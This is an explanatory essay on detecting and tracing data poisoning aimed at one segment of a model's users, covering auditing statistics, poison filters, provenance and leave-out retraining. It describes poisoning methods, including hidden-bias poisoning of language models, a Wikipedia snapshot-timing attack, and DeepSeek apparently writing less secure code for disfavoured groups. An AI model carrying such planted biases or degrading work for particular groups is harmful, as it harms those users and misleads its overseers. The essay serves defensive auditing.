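To act on a discovered group, an operator has to work out what its members have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this with 15 computer science students and a model that detects objects in photographs. Each student saw 12 groups of images, found by Domino, by another method called PlaneSpot, or by picking errors at random. The students described where they thought the model was failing, for example in images of broccoli on pizza. The researchers then looked for new images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was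 at least 20 points below normal.

Among the 136 descriptions that could be checked, 73% of those for Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same explanation for only 25% of the groups found by Domino and PlaneSpot.

Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images shown were no more likely to be right. They were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of groups from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods pick out the errors within a larger group on which the model does fairly well. For example, a student might see 20 photographs of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong, but not the ones it got right. An operator should therefore treat any explanation as a guess and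 test it on new records. The students were also not experts in the subject of the images, and *Beyond Metadata* warns that groups discovered in medical data may still be hard to interpret clinically.

### Checking probabilities in overlapping groups

If a fraud model is well calibrated, 30% of the payments it gives a 30% chance of fraud are fraudulent. Multicalibration requires the model to be calibrated within each of many groups, including overlapping ones such as ticket sales, payments from one city, and ticket sales in that city.

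Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, define it as a limit on the following quantity for every group $h$ and every range of predicted probabilities $g$:

$$\Delta_{h,g} = \left| \mathbb{E}\left[ h(x)\, g(f(x))\, (y - f(x)) \right] \right|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted probability and $y$ is the outcome, 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise. $h$ is 1 when the payment is in the group, $g$ is 1 when its prediction is in the range, and each is 0 otherwise. The expression averages the gap between outcome and prediction over all payments, counting the gap as zero for any payment outside the group or range.

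A single limit for all groups would neglect small ones. Suppose poison makes the model give every ticket payment a 60% chance of fraud when the true rate is 10%. The gap is 50 points, but the ticket seller makes up only 1% of payments, so $\Delta$ is 0.005 and a limit of 0.01 would let it pass. Tax and colleagues allow the limit to depend on the group and scale it by:

$$\tau_h = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h(x) f(x)(1-f(x))]}$$

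For the ticket seller, $\tau_h$ is about 0.05, so an average gap of 0.005 gives a scaled gap of about 0.10. The same average gap across all payments would give a scaled gap of only about 0.02.

Companies have rarely used multicalibration, according to Tax and colleagues, partly because older methods required someone to list every group. Their method, MCGrad, needs only the attributes that define the groups, such as age and country. It trains a series of small decision trees on those attributes and the model's own predictions. The trees find regions where the predictions are too high or too low and correct those predictions. Because correcting one region can introduce errors in another, MCGrad repeats the process until accuracy on held-back data stops improving.

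On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by an average of 56%, compared with 12% for the better of two earlier multicalibration methods. When the researchers measured only groups listed in advance, the reductions were nearly equal, at 54% and 51%. Meta, where most of the researchers work, uses MCGrad in hundreds of models.

These tests did not involve poisoned data. MCGrad learns its corrections from labels, so enough false labels in a segment would make it move the predictions towards the answer the attacker wants. An operator worried about poisoning would have to fit and check the corrections on trusted records. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee useful predictions. A model that gives every ticket payment a 10% chance of fraud is perfectly calibrated for the ticket seller but doesn't distinguish stolen cards from legitimate ones.

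### After release

Customers can also run their own tests. If the ticket seller keeps 100 payments whose outcomes it knows, it can test each new version on them before accepting it. It is testing only one segment, so it needs no Bonferroni correction and has an 87% chance of noticing a fall from 90% to 80%. The payment company has a 35% chance of noticing the same fall with 100 records for each merchant. If all 100 merchants ran such tests, though, the company would receive about four mistaken complaints after every release.

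Complaints from a merchant's own customers are less reliable. Someone whose payment fails may buy elsewhere without anyone learning that the payment was legitimate. Disputes with the bank usually reveal stolen cards that the model accepted, but often weeks later.

A company that checks results continually gets more false alarms, because each check can raise one by chance. With a 5% risk at each of 12 monthly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) avoids this increase with a test that works like a series of bets.

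To test whether the model's accuracy for the ticket seller is still at least 90%, the company starts with an imaginary stake of 1. It multiplies the stake by 0.2/0.1 = 2 whenever the model is wrong, and by 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89 whenever it is right. If accuracy is 90%, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the company checks. With 100 merchants, the company would wait until a stake reached 2,000. On average, a merchant's stake would reach 2,000 in fewer than 30 records if the model's accuracy for that merchant had fallen to 50%, and in about 180 if it had fallen to 80%.

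By those numbers, if the company checks 20 payments per merchant each month and each result takes two months to arrive, harm could last about three and a half months before the company notices the collapse, and about eleven months before it notices the smaller fall.

Zhou and colleagues designed their test for auditors who don't know which group is failing and choose what to check next as results come in. In one experiment, they lowered a simulated model's accuracy on chemistry questions. An auditor who knew where the problem was could prove it with as few as 15 to 25 observations. Auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed the faulty model, so a pass is weak evidence that a model is sound if the search was poor. They also searched only for groups that made up at least 5% of the data, five times the ticket seller's share.

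In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) estimate that hospitals would take 6 to 12 months to detect poison that made a pneumonia model miss cases in one demographic group. They estimate more than a year for a cancer model that several hospitals train together, and three to five years for a system that allocates donor organs, where patient numbers are small and outcomes take years to emerge. These are expert judgments about hypothetical attacks, and they have little confidence in the organ estimate. They expect long delays partly because the errors would resemble known inequalities in health care, so staff might not suspect an attack.

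They also propose a check that needs no true labels, although they haven't tested it. Radiologists would review cases where the current model disagrees with earlier versions, looking for disagreements concentrated in one group. In the payment example, the company could detect a drop in accuracy on the day of release. Suppose the old model was right on 90% of the ticket seller's payments, and the new one gives a different answer on 40% of them. Each payment has only two possible answers, so the new model corrects at most 10% of the payments and makes new errors on at least 30%. Accuracy must therefore have fallen by at least 20 percentage points. The method fails if the old model was already poisoned.

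### Intersecting groups, privacy and false labels

Testing every segment may be impractical because there are so many. With ten yes-or-no attributes, an operator can form 59,049 groups by fixing some attributes and ignoring the others. By the formula above, with the Bonferroni correction for this many groups, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 315 records in each group, less than twice the 176 needed for 100 groups. Each record counts towards 1,024 groups, but the narrowest groups, which fix all ten attributes, don't overlap. There are 1,024 of these narrowest groups, so even if they were all the same size, the operator would need more than 320,000 trusted records.

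Research on multicalibration has found similar limits. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that halving the permitted error takes about eight times as many records when the number of groups grows as the permitted error shrinks. With a small fixed set of groups, it takes about four times as many. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), measuring a given model's multicalibration error can be computationally harder than training a multicalibrated model. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) restricts how complex the definitions of groups can be, which makes auditing more manageable and allows guarantees about new data. In practice, an operator would probably test the merchants and regions it knows, add a few combinations, and use slice discovery to suggest others.

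Measuring accuracy for each merchant raises fewer privacy problems than measuring it for each patient group, because the company already has the merchants' names. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review that found fewer than 4% of AI medical devices approved in the US reported race or ethnicity. Abtahi and colleagues say that US and European privacy laws allow some security checks across patients, but that many hospitals avoid these checks for fear of breaking the rules. They consider the hurdles operational rather than legally insurmountable.

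Not recording group membership may also hinder the defender more than the attacker. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that networks can predict patients' demographics from X-rays, so an attacker could find a group's members without demographic records. European law has become somewhat more permissive about such data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment broadened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

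Testing each segment can also fail if the attacker gets false labels into the test set, as in the earlier example where the poisoned model scored higher than the clean one for the ticket seller. One warning sign would be the old model suddenly doing badly on the newest test records.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires their training, validation and test data to take account of the geographical setting in which they will be used, as far as their purpose requires. Article 15 requires developers to declare a system's accuracy and, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, to protect it against attacks such as data poisoning. Neither article requires a separate accuracy test for each region. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that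 the July 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment. For systems built into regulated products such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page gives the date as 2 August 2028. The Act's entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so the payment company's model would probably not count as high-risk.

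## Finding the poison and tracing its source

A per-segment test can show that a model has become worse for the ticket seller, but it doesn't identify the training records responsible. An operator can look for them with a filter, which finds and deletes suspicious records, often before anyone notices any harm. The operator can also start from the harm and trace it back to a contributor.

### What the filters look for

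TRIM deletes the records that the model fits worst. It trains a model on all the records, computes the loss on each one, keeps those with the lowest loss and retrains on them, repeating until the selection stops changing. The user has to specify how many records to delete. SEVER is similar but uses gradients, the directions in which individual records push the model's parameters. It deletes records whose gradients are unusual enough to bias training. Researchers designed both methods to counter attacks that lower accuracy everywhere.

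Two other filters, designed to detect backdoors, examine the network's internal representations. Activation clustering divides the records that share a label into clusters with similar representations and treats a small, separate cluster as suspicious. The spectral signatures method finds the main direction in which the representations vary and flags the records that lie furthest out along it.

All these filters rely on a training set or model that the poison may already have distorted. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) notes this dependence and calls outlier removal brittle. It adds that poison made to look inconspicuous is hard to detect as an outlier.

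### Tests against segment attacks

Jagielski and colleagues tested all four filters on their own attacks. They gave TRIM and SEVER the exact number of poison samples, which a real operator wouldn't know, and limited each to five rounds of retraining. The table shows target damage in percentage points for the worst-hit clusters of face photographs, using the small network. The averages are calculated from the published figures.

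| Segments | No filter | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-hit, α = 2 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| Second, α = 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| Third, α = 2 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| Fourth, α = 2 | 24 | 26 | 18 |
| Average of four, α = 2 | 33.0 | 12.3 | 17.5 |
| Average of four, α = 1 | 19.0 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| Average of four, α = 0.5 | 13.0 | 2.3 | 4.5 |

TRIM removed all the damage to one segment, but the damage to another rose from 24 to 26 points. With about 60 test photographs per cluster, that rise amounts to roughly one photograph, so it is better read as no improvement than as extra harm. Both filters helped quite a lot on average, but the team had picked these segments because they did so badly without a filter, so a second measurement would tend to look better even if the filters did nothing. TRIM was much less useful on film reviews. At α = 2, it didn't reduce the damage at all for the lightly trained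 BERT, and reduced it by only about 8% for the fully trained one.

The backdoor filters did worse. Each was tested on the most damaged segment, at α = 1 for the faces and α = 2 for the reviews.

| Data | Filter | Poison found | Training data removed | Damage before | Damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| Faces | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |
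| Film reviews | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| Film reviews | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |

Activation clustering found every poison sample among the face images, but accuracy on the segment was still 18.8 points lower than with a clean model. Since the poison was gone, most of that loss presumably came from the filter, which had deleted about 1,800 images to remove a few dozen poison samples. The filter also lowered accuracy outside the segment by 3.8 points.

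On the reviews, spectral signatures deleted 15% of the data and found 13.3% of the poison. That is no better than deleting 15% of the records at random, which would find 15% of the poison on average.

### How a filter can delete the genuine records

Jagielski and colleagues illustrate the problem with an artificial dataset of three segments, each with 20 genuine records. They add 30 poison samples to one segment, which makes a simple classifier (logistic regression) learn the wrong label there. The model now misclassifies the segment's genuine records, so they have the highest loss. TRIM deletes them and keeps the poison, and the next model is even less accurate.

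The ticket seller's records show when this happens. Suppose the company runs TRIM on these records alone, 900 labelled "legitimate" and 100 labelled "fraud", and the model gives each label a probability equal to its share of the records. The loss on a record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the record's label. If an attacker adds 700 poison samples labelled "fraud", that label is still less common, with 800 records against 900, so its loss is higher, at 0.75 per record against 0.64. If TRIM is set to delete 700 records, it deletes 700 of those labelled "fraud", which restores the original proportions.

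With 1,200 poison samples, 1,300 records are labelled "fraud" and 900 "legitimate". The loss is now 0.89 on a record labelled "legitimate" and 0.53 on one labelled "fraud". TRIM deletes all 900 legitimate payments first, then 300 others, leaving 1,000 records all labelled "fraud". For a model that takes a majority vote, the filter therefore works only while the poison is doing no harm. Real networks lose accuracy before the poison has a majority, so a filter is more likely to help them, as the results at α = 0.5 suggest.

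Running TRIM on all 100 merchants together wouldn't solve this. If the other merchants have the same mix of labels, the model gives a genuine fraud there a probability of only 10%, for a loss of 2.3. There are 9,900 such frauds, so a filter set to delete 1,200 records would delete only these, and the company would lose the examples it most needs for detecting fraud.

### Why small groups look like poison

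Some training methods do the opposite of filtering by giving extra weight to records that are hard for the model to learn. They are meant to help minority groups when nobody has recorded who belongs to them. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how these methods handle poisoned records. One of them, Just Train Twice (JTT), trains a first model, collects the training records it gets wrong, and trains a second model on a dataset that repeats those records many times.

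One experiment used Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 training images in which most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water. The smallest group, water birds on land, made up about 1% of the images. The attacker took ordinary pictures of land birds on land, labelled them "water bird" and added enough of them to make up 2% of the training data. Just Train Twice (JTT) then repeated 98.2% of the poison samples and 94.6% of the smallest group, but only 4.8% of the images in the large groups. Since it repeated each selected image 100 times, about 96 poison samples had the weight of more than 9,000.

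The attack lowered accuracy on the targeted group by 31.4% relative to a model without poison. When the team stopped JTT from repeating any poison, that group's accuracy fell by 0.8%. The victims belonged to a large group, and overall accuracy fell from 90.8% to 66.0%, so any release check would have caught this attack. The result still shows that a method meant to help small groups can make weak poison effective.

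Whether JTT is worth the risk depends on how much of the training data is poisoned. On the CelebA faces, with 0.5% poisoned, accuracy on the worst-served group was 83.3% with JTT and 41.1% with ordinary training, while the targeted group lost 6.3% of its accuracy under JTT. With 2% poisoned, the targeted group lost 46.8% under JTT, and the worst-served group's accuracy was only slightly higher than with ordinary training (48.2% against 45.6%). The attack had almost no effect under ordinary training at either rate.

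Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, poison has a higher loss than any genuine group. In a task with two classes, if the model gives a record's correct label a probability of 95%, it gives the flipped label only 5%, so a copy with the flipped label is more difficult for the model than records from even a badly served minority. A method that repeats difficult records will repeat this poison, while a filter that deletes only the most difficult ones could remove the poison before deleting the minority's genuine records.

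The proof assumes that the attacker copies records from the group the model handles best, but a small customer is often not in that group. If poison has already reduced the probability of the correct label to 40% in the customer's segment, the model gives the flipped label 60%, and the genuine records look more suspicious than the poison. This is why TRIM deleted the genuine records in the artificial example.

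### The dilemma for small customers

Deleting outliers can harm the same groups that JTT is meant to help. In experiments by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, EPIc, a defence that repeatedly deletes training records with isolated gradients, removed most of the poison but also removed records from the smallest group at a similar rate. In a backdoor test on a tenth of CelebA, accuracy on the worst-served group was 54.8% when the team protected minority records from deletion and 40.5% when it didn't. Overall accuracy was about 94% both times, so an operator who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the harm.

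The gap narrowed as the dataset grew, from 14.3 points on a tenth of CelebA to 9.2 on a fifth, 3.9 on half and 2.3 on the whole dataset. That last gap was smaller than the variation between runs. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues stress that the gap persisted, but the trend suggests that a filter does the most harm when a group has very few records, as a small merchant would.

Federated learning has the same difficulty. One common defence takes the median of the clients' proposed changes to each parameter instead of the average, so that a few extreme updates have little effect. In the same study, this defence lowered accuracy for the worst-served group by 23.7 points and left overall accuracy practically unchanged. *FedVal* (Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) explains why such defences tend to discard too much. The server picks clients at random, so the number of malicious ones varies from round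 to round, and a server that discards a fixed number of updates has to set that number high enough for the rounds with many malicious clients. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and 10 take part in each round, the average is one malicious client per round, but about 6% of rounds have three or more. A server that always discards the three most unusual updates will usually discard honest ones too, and a client with rare data may never contribute.

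Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues combined the two approaches, using EPIc to find likely poison and stopping JTT from repeating it, but this didn't solve the problem. They could bring a backdoor's success rate below 1% only by lowering accuracy on the worst-served group by more than 35 points. They think a carefully chosen set of clean records, balanced across groups, might help a filter distinguish minority groups' records from poison, but such a set is hard to build.

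An operator can at least find out whom its filter harms. Bi and colleagues recommend checking filters within harmless subgroups, because a filter may exclude far more genuine records from an unusual group than from others. If 100 merchants are the same size, and a filter deletes 1% of the genuine records at 99 of them and all of those at the ticket seller, the overall rate of 1.99% hides the problem. The operator could run the filter on trusted records from each merchant and measure the share it would delete. Where that share is high, a person could review the flagged records before the operator deletes any.

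### Poison with nothing unusual about it

Some poison is very hard for filters to detect. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that work on the data alone against poison they made to give a model a hidden bias towards chosen people, countries and religions. Two of their filters removed every sample of a standard backdoor triggered by an odd word. But a language model used as a filter flagged at most 5.8% of the hidden-bias samples, even when given a full description of the attack. Paraphrasing every answer often weakened the bias but didn't reliably remove it.

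Activation clustering and spectral signatures were also tried. GPT-4.1 Mini named Catholicism in 66% of its answers to questions about its favourite things after a random tenth of the data was deleted, compared with 56% after activation clustering and 72% after spectral signatures.

These tests were harder for the filters than most real cases would be. Every record in the main datasets was poisoned, so the filters had no clean majority to compare against, and any record they kept was still poisoned. The attack also changed a model's opinions rather than its accuracy for one segment. Draganov and colleagues conclude that operators should combine records of where the data came from with checks on the whole dataset and audits of the finished model.

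### Knowing where each record came from

To test how a model performs without one contributor's data, a company has to know which records that contributor supplied. For every record, it would need to log the account that supplied it, the time it arrived and any later changes. It would need to log the same details separately for the label, because the label may come from someone else. If an insider changes the labels on the ticket seller's payments, the payments still come from an honest merchant, and only the edit history reveals the change. The company also needs a list of the records used to train each version of the model.

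A record's origin doesn't show that its content is true. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on datasets made from Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its pages at regular intervals. An attacker edits a page just before Wikipedia copies it, leaving volunteers too little time to undo the change first. The altered text would still be correctly labelled as coming from Wikipedia. The paper also points out that standard security procedures don't cover insiders, or outsiders who use a trusted contributor's name.

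Keeping an old copy of the data also helps. Esfandiari and colleagues prove that if a source was once clean, effective poisoning leaves a statistical difference that a reasonably fast test can detect better than chance. This is consistent with the impossibility results for segments, which apply when the learner has no clean data for comparison. Their definitions cover poison that relies on a trigger, so the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to a segment attack.

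Hidden marks can sometimes identify a source when the paperwork is missing. In fingerprinting, which Bi and colleagues review, a dataset's owner gives each recipient a copy with a different hidden signal. If a copy turns up later, the owner checks which recipient's signal matches it best. A company that sends records to several labelling firms could use this to identify which firm handled a batch.

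Investigators can also attribute records to sources by natural patterns in the data, but Bi and colleagues warn that this becomes less reliable when sources overlap. It could mislead investigators in a label-flipping attack, because the attacker builds the poison from records that resemble the target's. A method that matches records to the most similar source would probably attribute the poison to the ticket seller.

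### Testing each contribution

Nelson and colleagues, who poisoned the spam filter SpamBayes, also proposed a defence called Reject on Negative Impact (RONI). *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) describes how RONI measures each email's effect on training and discards those that do a lot of harm. The operator trains one classifier with the email and one without it, then compares the two on held-back messages. The threshold for rejection depends on the average harm that training emails do, according to *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018).

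RONI requires a lot of computation because every record needs its own training runs. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) adds that RONI can overfit when the dataset is small compared with the number of inputs per record.

RONI can also miss poison aimed at one segment because it judges records by their effect on overall performance, which hardly changes even when the test covers all the poison aimed at the ticket seller. It can also penalize an honest contributor. If a contributor's records raise accuracy for the ticket seller by 20 points and lower it by 0.3 points for everyone else, overall accuracy falls by about 0.1 points, so RONI would count the contribution as harmful.

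A variant called tRONI measures only the effect on the attacker's target. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* objects that the defender must already know the target. An operator with trusted test records for every merchant can avoid this requirement by scoring each trained model on all 100 merchants separately. This needs no extra training, but running 100 tests requires a stricter standard of evidence.

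Testing single records would still miss most segment attacks. If the ticket seller's model predicts by majority vote and the attacker has added 1,200 poison samples, removing any one of them doesn't change the prediction, because "fraud" still wins by 1,299 to 900. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* likewise notes that poison samples that do little harm individually may evade both RONI and tRONI. The company should therefore test all of a contributor's records together.

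In federated learning, the server can check each client's update without seeing that client's records. Valadi and colleagues' method scores each update on a validation set that the server keeps, and gives better updates more weight. They report that as few as ten validation records per class can be enough. To protect one region, the server would need some validation records from that region.

### Estimating influence without retraining

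Influence functions, which attackers can use to improve poison, can also help a defender to find it. For a set $V$ of trusted records from the segment, removing one training record changes the average loss by about:

$$\Delta_V \approx \frac{1}{n}\, g_V^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

Here $n$ is the number of training records, $g_V$ is the gradient of the average loss on the trusted records, $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on the training record, and $H$ is the Hessian. If $\Delta_V$ is negative, removing the record should improve the model for the segment. An operator can sum $\Delta_V$ over each contributor's records and investigate the contributors with the most negative totals.

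Calculating influence takes a lot of computation because of the Hessian. *HINT* (2023) therefore measures a training record's effect on a whole group of validation records at once, which is possible because influence is additive. To trace the poison, the company can therefore do the hardest part of the calculation once per merchant and reuse the result for every training record.

Like tests of single records, influence estimates can miss harm that disappears only when many records are removed together, because the estimates describe small changes to the current model. In the clothing shop example, removing any one of the 60 records leaves the shop above the 50-record threshold, so the prediction doesn't change. Influence estimates are also unreliable on deep networks, so they are probably most useful for deciding which contributors to test first.

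### Retraining without one source

The most direct test is to retrain the model without a suspect's data. Testing 100 contributors one by one takes 100 training runs. If only one of them is responsible, halving the suspects is much faster. The company leaves out 50 contributors and checks whether accuracy for the ticket seller recovers. If it does, the culprit is among those 50, and otherwise among the rest. The company then halves the remaining suspects and repeats the test. Seven rounds are enough, because seven halvings can find one contributor among as many as 128.

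The company can even do the seven runs at the same time. It numbers the contributors from 1 to 100 in binary, which takes seven digits. The first run leaves out everyone whose first digit is 1, the second run everyone whose second digit is 1, and so on. The culprit's number has a 1 for each run in which the ticket seller's accuracy recovers and a 0 for each of the others.

Leaving out half the contributors also removes a lot of good data, which can change accuracy by itself. *TraceGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for poisoned data, controls for this by comparing removing the suspected records with removing the same amount of other data, using the same random seeds. Its experiments also include a model trained without any of the poison, to show how much improvement is possible. An operator can't train that model without knowing which records are poison, but it can leave out each half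 of the contributors in turn and compare the two results. That doubles the number of runs to 14.

Randomness in training can also send the search the wrong way. Suppose the poison has lowered accuracy for the ticket seller from 90% to 80%, and retraining alone typically moves it by 3 points. If the company counts anything above 85% as a recovery, each round has about a 5% chance of giving the wrong answer, so the chance that all seven rounds are right is about 71%. Averaging three runs per round raises this to nearly 99% but takes 21 runs. If accuracy has fallen by 40 points, one run per round is enough.

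### When the search finds the wrong culprit

Halving can fail if the poison comes from several accounts, whether they belong to one person or several. In the ticket seller's records, "legitimate" labels outnumber "fraud" labels by 800. Suppose two accounts each add 500 payments labelled "fraud", and the company puts the accounts in different halves. Leaving out either half removes 500 poison samples, which is enough to end the harm, so each half appears to be the only source. If each account adds 900 instead, leaving out either half still leaves 900 poison samples, which is enough to cause the harm, so neither half appears to be the source.

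The company can also start with data it trusts, including the ticket seller's own records, and test the effect of adding each contributor's data separately. This would expose both accounts that added 900 poison samples, because each is harmful alone. It would miss the two that added 500, because finding those requires testing contributors in pairs, and 100 contributors form 4,950 pairs.

A combination effect is worse, because it can make the victim look like the culprit. In the clothing shop example, leaving out the shop's own records ends the harm just as leaving out the poison does. If a company blamed the shop and excluded its data, the poison would remain, and the harm would return when the shop's records were restored. Other innocent contributors can also come under suspicion. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, leaving out the clean number lists would have stopped the German answers.

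Retraining therefore shows which data the harm depends on, but not which data is false. Someone has to check the records to find that out. The clothing shop could show that its 40 orders and their outcomes were real, while the 20 "returned" orders might all come from a few new buyer accounts.

### Attack, drift, labelling error or neglect

Low accuracy for one segment can have several causes, most of which don't involve an attacker. The cause may be drift, honest labelling errors, or neglect, where the model never worked well for the segment. The closest standard security advice is to watch for drift, but Esfandiari and colleagues note that this doesn't address poisoning directly, since many attacks leave validation results unchanged.

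The table lists the evidence that would usually distinguish the causes, provided the company still has a model from before the trouble started.

| Cause | The old model on new trusted records | The segment's training labels, checked independently | Retraining without the suspected source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with false labels | Still accurate | Many wrong, mostly from a few contributors | Accuracy usually recovers |
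| Honest labelling error | Still accurate | Many wrong, often after a change of labeller, software or rules | Accuracy usually recovers |
| Drift | Also less accurate than before | Mostly right, but some records out of date | Little change |
| Neglect | Never accurate | Mostly right, but often few records | Little change |

Checking labels will probably take the least work of these tests, because the company already knows which segment to look at. If an attacker has matched the ticket seller's 1,000 genuine records with 1,000 false ones, a random sample of 20 will contain about ten false labels. If there are only honest mistakes, affecting 5% of labels, the sample will contain about one wrong label. Finding five or more would be strong evidence of another cause, because honest mistakes would produce that many only about 0.3% of the time. For payments, the company could ask the cardholders,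 and might discover that some of the payments never took place.

Telling an attack from a labelling error is much harder, because false labels do the same damage whether or not they are deliberate. A faulty program at one merchant could report every refund as fraud, but an error like this would probably affect all of that merchant's reports. If a contributor's labels are wrong only on payments that resemble a rival's, that is harder to explain as a mistake, especially if the accounts are new or the buyers don't exist.

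An attacker can also leave no false labels to find, as Chang and colleagues' weaker attacker did. Retraining without the attacker's data would still reveal the harm, but it would look just like the harm that one hospital's honest X-rays can do to another hospital's patients.

### DeepSeek and code for disfavoured groups

Outsiders can establish little without access to the training data, as a 2025 case shows. That September, the *Washington Post* reported on tests of DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, by the US security firm CrowdStrike. The model's code was more likely to contain security flaws when the request said the program was for a group or region disfavoured by the Chinese government, such as Falun Gong or Tibet.

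This is a loss of quality for particular groups, but nobody has established its cause. DeepSeek's developers might have trained the model to behave this way, or someone else might have poisoned its data. The training data might also contain worse code associated with those groups, or training the model to avoid certain political subjects might have had side effects on the code it writes. Only the first two explanations involve intent, but all four could produce the same flawed code.

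Outsiders can narrow down the cause a little. They can send the same request many times, changing only the name of the group and including some names that are equally rare but not politically sensitive. If those names also led to worse code, neglect would be a likely explanation. They can also repeat the test on other companies' models. If those models showed the same pattern, the cause would more likely be public data they all learned from. If only DeepSeek showed it, the cause would more likely be in its own training, but the test still wouldn't show whether anyone had intended it. To establish intent, investigators would need the training records and their origins, or earlier versions of the model.
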